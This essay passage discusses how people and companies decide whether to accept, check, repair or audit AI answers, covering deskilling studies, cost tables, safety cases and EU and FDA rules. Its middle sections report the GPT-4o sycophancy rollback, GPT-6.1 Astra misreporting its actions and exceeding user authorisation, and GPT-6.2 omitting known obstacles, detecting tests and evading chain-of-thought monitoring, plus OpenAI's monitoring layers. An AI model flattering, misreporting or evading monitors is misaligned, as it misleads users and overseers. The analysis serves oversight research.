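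Doctors in that trial gained very little from a system that would have outperformed them. Some may have read a correct diagnosis and rejected it, which is an example of the reconciliation problem. Others may have asked the model about only part of the case, so it never produced its best answer. The trial used six written cases with all the relevant facts already collected, whereas a doctor seeing a patient has to ask the right questions to get those facts, so the result doesn't mean that hospitals should leave doctors out.

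### Whether long use weakens the ability to check

People who hand tasks to an AI system may lose the skill they need to check its work. One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards* argues that every task given to an AI system is a lost chance to develop the judgement needed to evaluate such work. This is plausible for beginners, who haven't yet developed that judgement. For experts, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies.

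During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. They compared 1,443 such procedures by 19 experienced doctors, as The Decoder reports. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the centres had AI and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

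If the patients were comparable, doctors without the software now missed about a fifth of the cases they would once have found. But the study was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but patients could have differed in other ways.

Another figure makes me cautious. The ASCO Post reports that after AI was introduced, doctors *with* AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the software helps at all, either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would also explain some of the fall in the detection rate without AI. The study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, draws a different conclusion from it, suggesting that doctors in earlier randomised trials may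 already have lost some skill through using AI, which would have made the software look more helpful than it was.

The study also covers only one AI system, and it measured how well doctors find adenomas without the software, not whether they notice when the software misses one. The two skills are related, though, because a doctor can catch a miss only by seeing the adenoma herself.

### Short tasks and real work

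Nearly all of these experiments last an hour or less and involve a system that participants have just started using. The advice is wrong much more often than in ordinary use, participants can't ask a colleague, and no patient or client suffers from a mistake. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the results. At work, people have more reason to be careful and may learn which questions their system handles badly. But they are also busier, and after months of correct answers they may stop checking them.

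A trial in real clinics found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists who received a chatbot's assessment of a patient wrote different notes from those who did not. A program that tried to tell the two sets of notes apart did no better than chance, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. But the notes would have been similar anyway if the assessments were mostly sensible, so the trial doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong one.

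To find out whether training or design can help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, researchers would have to study them in their own jobs for about a year. A hospital or a large law firm could mix old cases with known answers into the normal workload. The system's answer would be wrong in some of these cases, and the software would flag the error before anyone acted on it. Some staff would get training, some would have to give their own answer before seeing the system's, some would see a confidence display, and some would use the system as usual. Another group would continue working without AI.

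The researchers would record how often each group accepted right answers, how often it accepted wrong ones, and how long the work took. A measure makes people selective if they accept wrong answers less often and right answers at least as often, and this is still true after a year. Every few months, everyone would also do some cases without the system. If staff who used AI got worse at these and the group without AI did not, that would be much stronger evidence of lost skill than the colonoscopy study.

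Old cases are necessary because real mistakes are too rare. Researchers have to show each group about 350 wrong answers to reliably detect a drop from 40% to 30% in how often people accept them. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that would take 7,000 ordinary cases per group. The researchers should still keep the planted mistakes fairly rare, because staff who see a wrong answer every morning will be more alert than staff who see one a year.

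## How developers choose between accepting, checking, repairing and auditing

A company that has measured how many wrong answers its staff let through can compare what a check costs with what it saves, and do the same for the other responses. As an example with invented figures, suppose a software company sells answers to contract questions like the manager's, and one answer in 50 is wrong. Most mistakes do little damage but a few are very expensive, so a wrong answer costs the customer $5,000 on average.

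### What each response costs

If the company delivers the answers as they are, the expected loss is 2% of $5,000, or $100 per answer.

It could instead pay a person $20 to check each answer. If the check catches 90% of the errors, 0.2% of the delivered answers are still wrong. That adds $10 in losses, for a total of $30.

An automatic repair step costs $2 per answer and lowers the error rate to 1.2%, including the errors it introduces into correct answers. The total cost is then $62.

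An audit followed by model repair costs $1 million once and lowers the error rate to 0.5%. This leaves $25 in losses per answer, plus the answer's share of the million:

| Cost per answer | 10,000 answers | 50,000 answers | 200,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Check | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Output repair | $62 | $62 | $62 | $62 |
| Audit and model repair | $125 | $45 | $30 | $26 |

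The audit becomes cheaper than accepting after about 13,300 answers, cheaper than output repair after about 27,000, and cheaper than checking after 200,000. The manager may ask a few hundred questions a year, so an audit would never save her money, but it could save money for a vendor with thousands of customers.

The company can also repair the answers automatically and then have a person check them, for a total of $28 (2 + 20 + 6), slightly less than checking alone. But this assumes that the person still catches 90% of the remaining errors. If the repair step has removed the easy ones and the person catches only 85% of the rest, the total is $31.

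The cheapest option for the vendor changes if its customers bear most of the loss. Suppose the vendor pays only a tenth of it, through refunds and lost business. Accepting then costs the vendor $10 per answer, checking $21 and automatic repair $8, so it would choose automatic repair. For the vendor and its customers together, repair still costs $62 and checking $30. This may be one reason providers like quick fixes, besides the practical reasons Tang and colleagues give. Making vendors liable for more of the loss would change the choice.

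Figures for the computing that monitoring requires are hard to find, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its own models adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run them. Small programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If an alert suggests a serious violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

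This audits everything using few resources and reserves human review, which takes more, for a few cases. It checks for problems such as data theft and unauthorised access, though, and would not detect a misread contract.

### Where the sum breaks down

The company can know that 2% of its answers are wrong only if somebody has scored a representative sample. With these prices, checking is cheaper than accepting when the error rate is above about 0.44%, because each caught error saves $5,000 and the check catches nine in ten. By the 3/n bound, the company would need a sample of about 675 answers with no mistakes to show that its error rate is below that threshold.

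An audit can therefore be valuable even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose the company thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. If it can only accept or check, it should check every answer, at an average cost of $25.25 each. If it knew the rate, it would check at 2% (for $30 per answer) and accept at 0.1% (for $5), an average of $17.50. Over 100,000 answers, knowing the rate would save an average of $775,000.

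But scoring 1,000 random answers at $20 each would distinguish these two rates for $20,000, so an audit that reveals only the overall error rate is poor value. An audit is worth more if it finds a recurring fault, such as overlooking annexes, that would raise the error rate on questions few customers have asked yet.

Averages also don't show whether errors occur independently or all at once. If 10,000 customers ask one question each and the mistakes are independent, about 200 answers will be wrong and the losses will be close to $1 million. If all the customers ask about the same standard clause, and there is a 2% chance that the model misreads it for everyone, the expected loss is still $1 million, but the vendor loses either nothing or $50 million. A vendor with $10 million in reserve would survive the first situation but might not survive the second.

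Checking a small share of the answers helps a lot when the model repeats the same mistake in all of them. Checking one answer in 20 would cost the company an average of $1 per answer. If the model misreads the clause for everyone, these checks have only about a 1% chance of missing the fault in the first 100 answers. They would catch less than 5% of independent mistakes.

An expected-cost calculation is least useful when a loss can't be reversed. OpenAI could publish 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdraw three the next day because hardly anyone had relied on them yet, but a company can't undo a death or a leak of medical records. If the loss is large enough, the result also depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion adds $1,000 to the expected cost of an answer, while a one-in-a-billion chance adds $1. Few companies could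 score enough answers to rule out even the larger probability.

Developers who face such losses usually set a limit on the risk and look for evidence that the system stays below it, without putting a price on the harm. They have had to make these decisions for models already in use and models about to be released.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and it also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response, which began with the quickest remedy:

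1. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation.
2. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.
3. They then examined how the update had passed their tests, and published their findings on 2 May.

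The new system prompt reduced much of the harm but left the faulty weights in use. OpenAI then removed those weights by restoring the old version, which it could do without knowing what had gone wrong. The examination came too late to help people who had used the faulty version, but it could prevent a similar release. Repairing first and examining later made sense because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

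That figure comes from OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Only the later account mentioned that, before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

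Adding users to the trial would not have helped, because the trial measured their approval, which flattery tends to raise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers. Even a long record of satisfied users may therefore provide little evidence that the answers are right.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, had combined badly. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements look good. Until then it had used its tests for these two problems mostly to track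 progress.

A year later, tests still missed some faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This time, staff found the faults before the public had access to the model.

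### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model behaved more deceptively than GPT-6 Astra in the company's own tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It did not always report its actions accurately, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

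Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its own work, so in this case safety and commercial interest largely favored the same decision.

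OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The company had probably become more cautious, but the evidence against release was also clearer the second time, because the measurements themselves were bad. In 2025, OpenAI had given good measurements more weight than a few people's impressions. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old when OpenAI held back its successor, so the company already had a recent model to sell.

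Withholding a model is not one of the four responses, because nobody outside the company receives an answer to accept or correct. In this case, OpenAI withheld the model because of an audit of its behaviour. It then hoped to train the same underlying model further, which would count as repairing the model.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's capabilities and risks, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

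OpenAI withheld one model partly because of its inaccurate reports, then released GPT-6.2, which did worse on a related measure than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. The summary does not show how much better GPT-6.2 is than the withheld model. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. Similar test scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for GPT-6.2 than they were for GPT-6 Astra.

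An audit also costs more per answer when new versions come out often. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the contract company answers 1,000 questions a day and its audit applies to only one version, it can spread the million dollars over 75,000 answers. The audit then costs about $38 per answer, more than checking. Some findings would probably still hold for the next version, but the company would have to test which ones.

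Anthropic delayed at an earlier stage, postponing the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. A delay gives people time to examine existing models, but it doesn't show how they used that time. Google did nearly the opposite with Photos, keeping the product available and blocking one faulty label for years.

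### Safety cases

A company that can't estimate the cost of a disaster can still use a safety case to explain why it thinks one is unlikely. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Developers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments.

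The contract company might claim that at most one answer in 10,000 leads a customer to end a contract wrongly. As evidence, it could show that at most 1% of the model's answers contain such a mistake, and that its reviewers miss only 1% of planted ones. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch the model's own mistakes as often as planted ones. If they catch only 80% of the model's own, the limit rises to one in 500. Writing the argument down makes it easier for a critic to find that assumption.

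*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to catastrophes caused by AI and distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Audits provide much of the evidence for trustworthiness, while control measures rely more on checking and blocking what the system does. Relying on AI advisers again raises the problem of accepting an answer because of the adviser's record.

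On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that move towards safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they don't cover the use of a finished model. Developers would:

- clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit them
- measure how often models recognise a test, and stop if this exceeds a set limit
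- hide the chain of thought from automatic graders
- keep records of what models do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards
- monitor training as it happens, with a system that can pause a run and call a person.

Most of these measures make an audit possible or protect its evidence. The guidelines also call for written dissents before a run, approval by senior managers, and a root-cause investigation after an incident. OpenAI treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

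thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One criticism was that it should count a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even if something prevents the attempt. This seems right, because an attempt that fails is evidence about the model, while the lack of damage may only be evidence about the barrier. Feakins and colleagues see significant limitations in how alignment researchers use safety cases more generally.

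By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release, and that these requirements slow releases. The company relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, containment fails to stop one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one in ten of those. If the layers fail independently, harm follows in one task out of a million. But if whatever defeats containment also defeats monitoring, the figure is one in 100,000, so a safety case needs evidence that the failures are independent.

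In a later proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that they would base the levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). At the first level, the requirements would focus on whether people can monitor the model, so this proposal favours auditing even more clearly.

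OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and developers must state that level in the instructions for use.

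The duty of oversight is a reason to check the system's answers and to repair the output when a person overrules the system, while the duty of accuracy is a reason to accept answers based on the system's measured record. Neither duty requires anyone to follow the whole computation.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since students whom Jones and colleagues had warned still followed wrong advice. A company could formally meet the duty by giving a person the power to overrule answers, yet still let most mistakes through. It would do better to plant mistakes and measure how often that person catches them.

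These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A system that answers the manager's question about her own supplier contract probably falls outside both groups, although one that helps a judge interpret the law would be high-risk.

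Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the most advanced models explain in a report why they consider the risks acceptable. This report resembles a safety case. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) describes how the company's practices fit this code and a Californian transparency law.

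Hatherley described the problem that a medical AI system may change after doctors have learned when to rely on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed this problem in its final guidance of December 2024. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device, but under the guidance it can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

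Suppose a company sells software that marks adenomas during a colonoscopy and wants to retrain it for a new camera. Its plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of the adenomas in recordings set aside for testing, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version finds 93%, the company has to keep the old one. Under this plan, the company chooses to repair the model, but only if it also checks the results against known answers.

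This suits a program with one measurable task. Such a plan is much harder to write for a general language model, because nobody can list in advance everything that retraining might change. The contract company could still choose its test questions and pass marks before it sees how the new version performs, so that it isn't tempted to lower the pass marks after a disappointing result.
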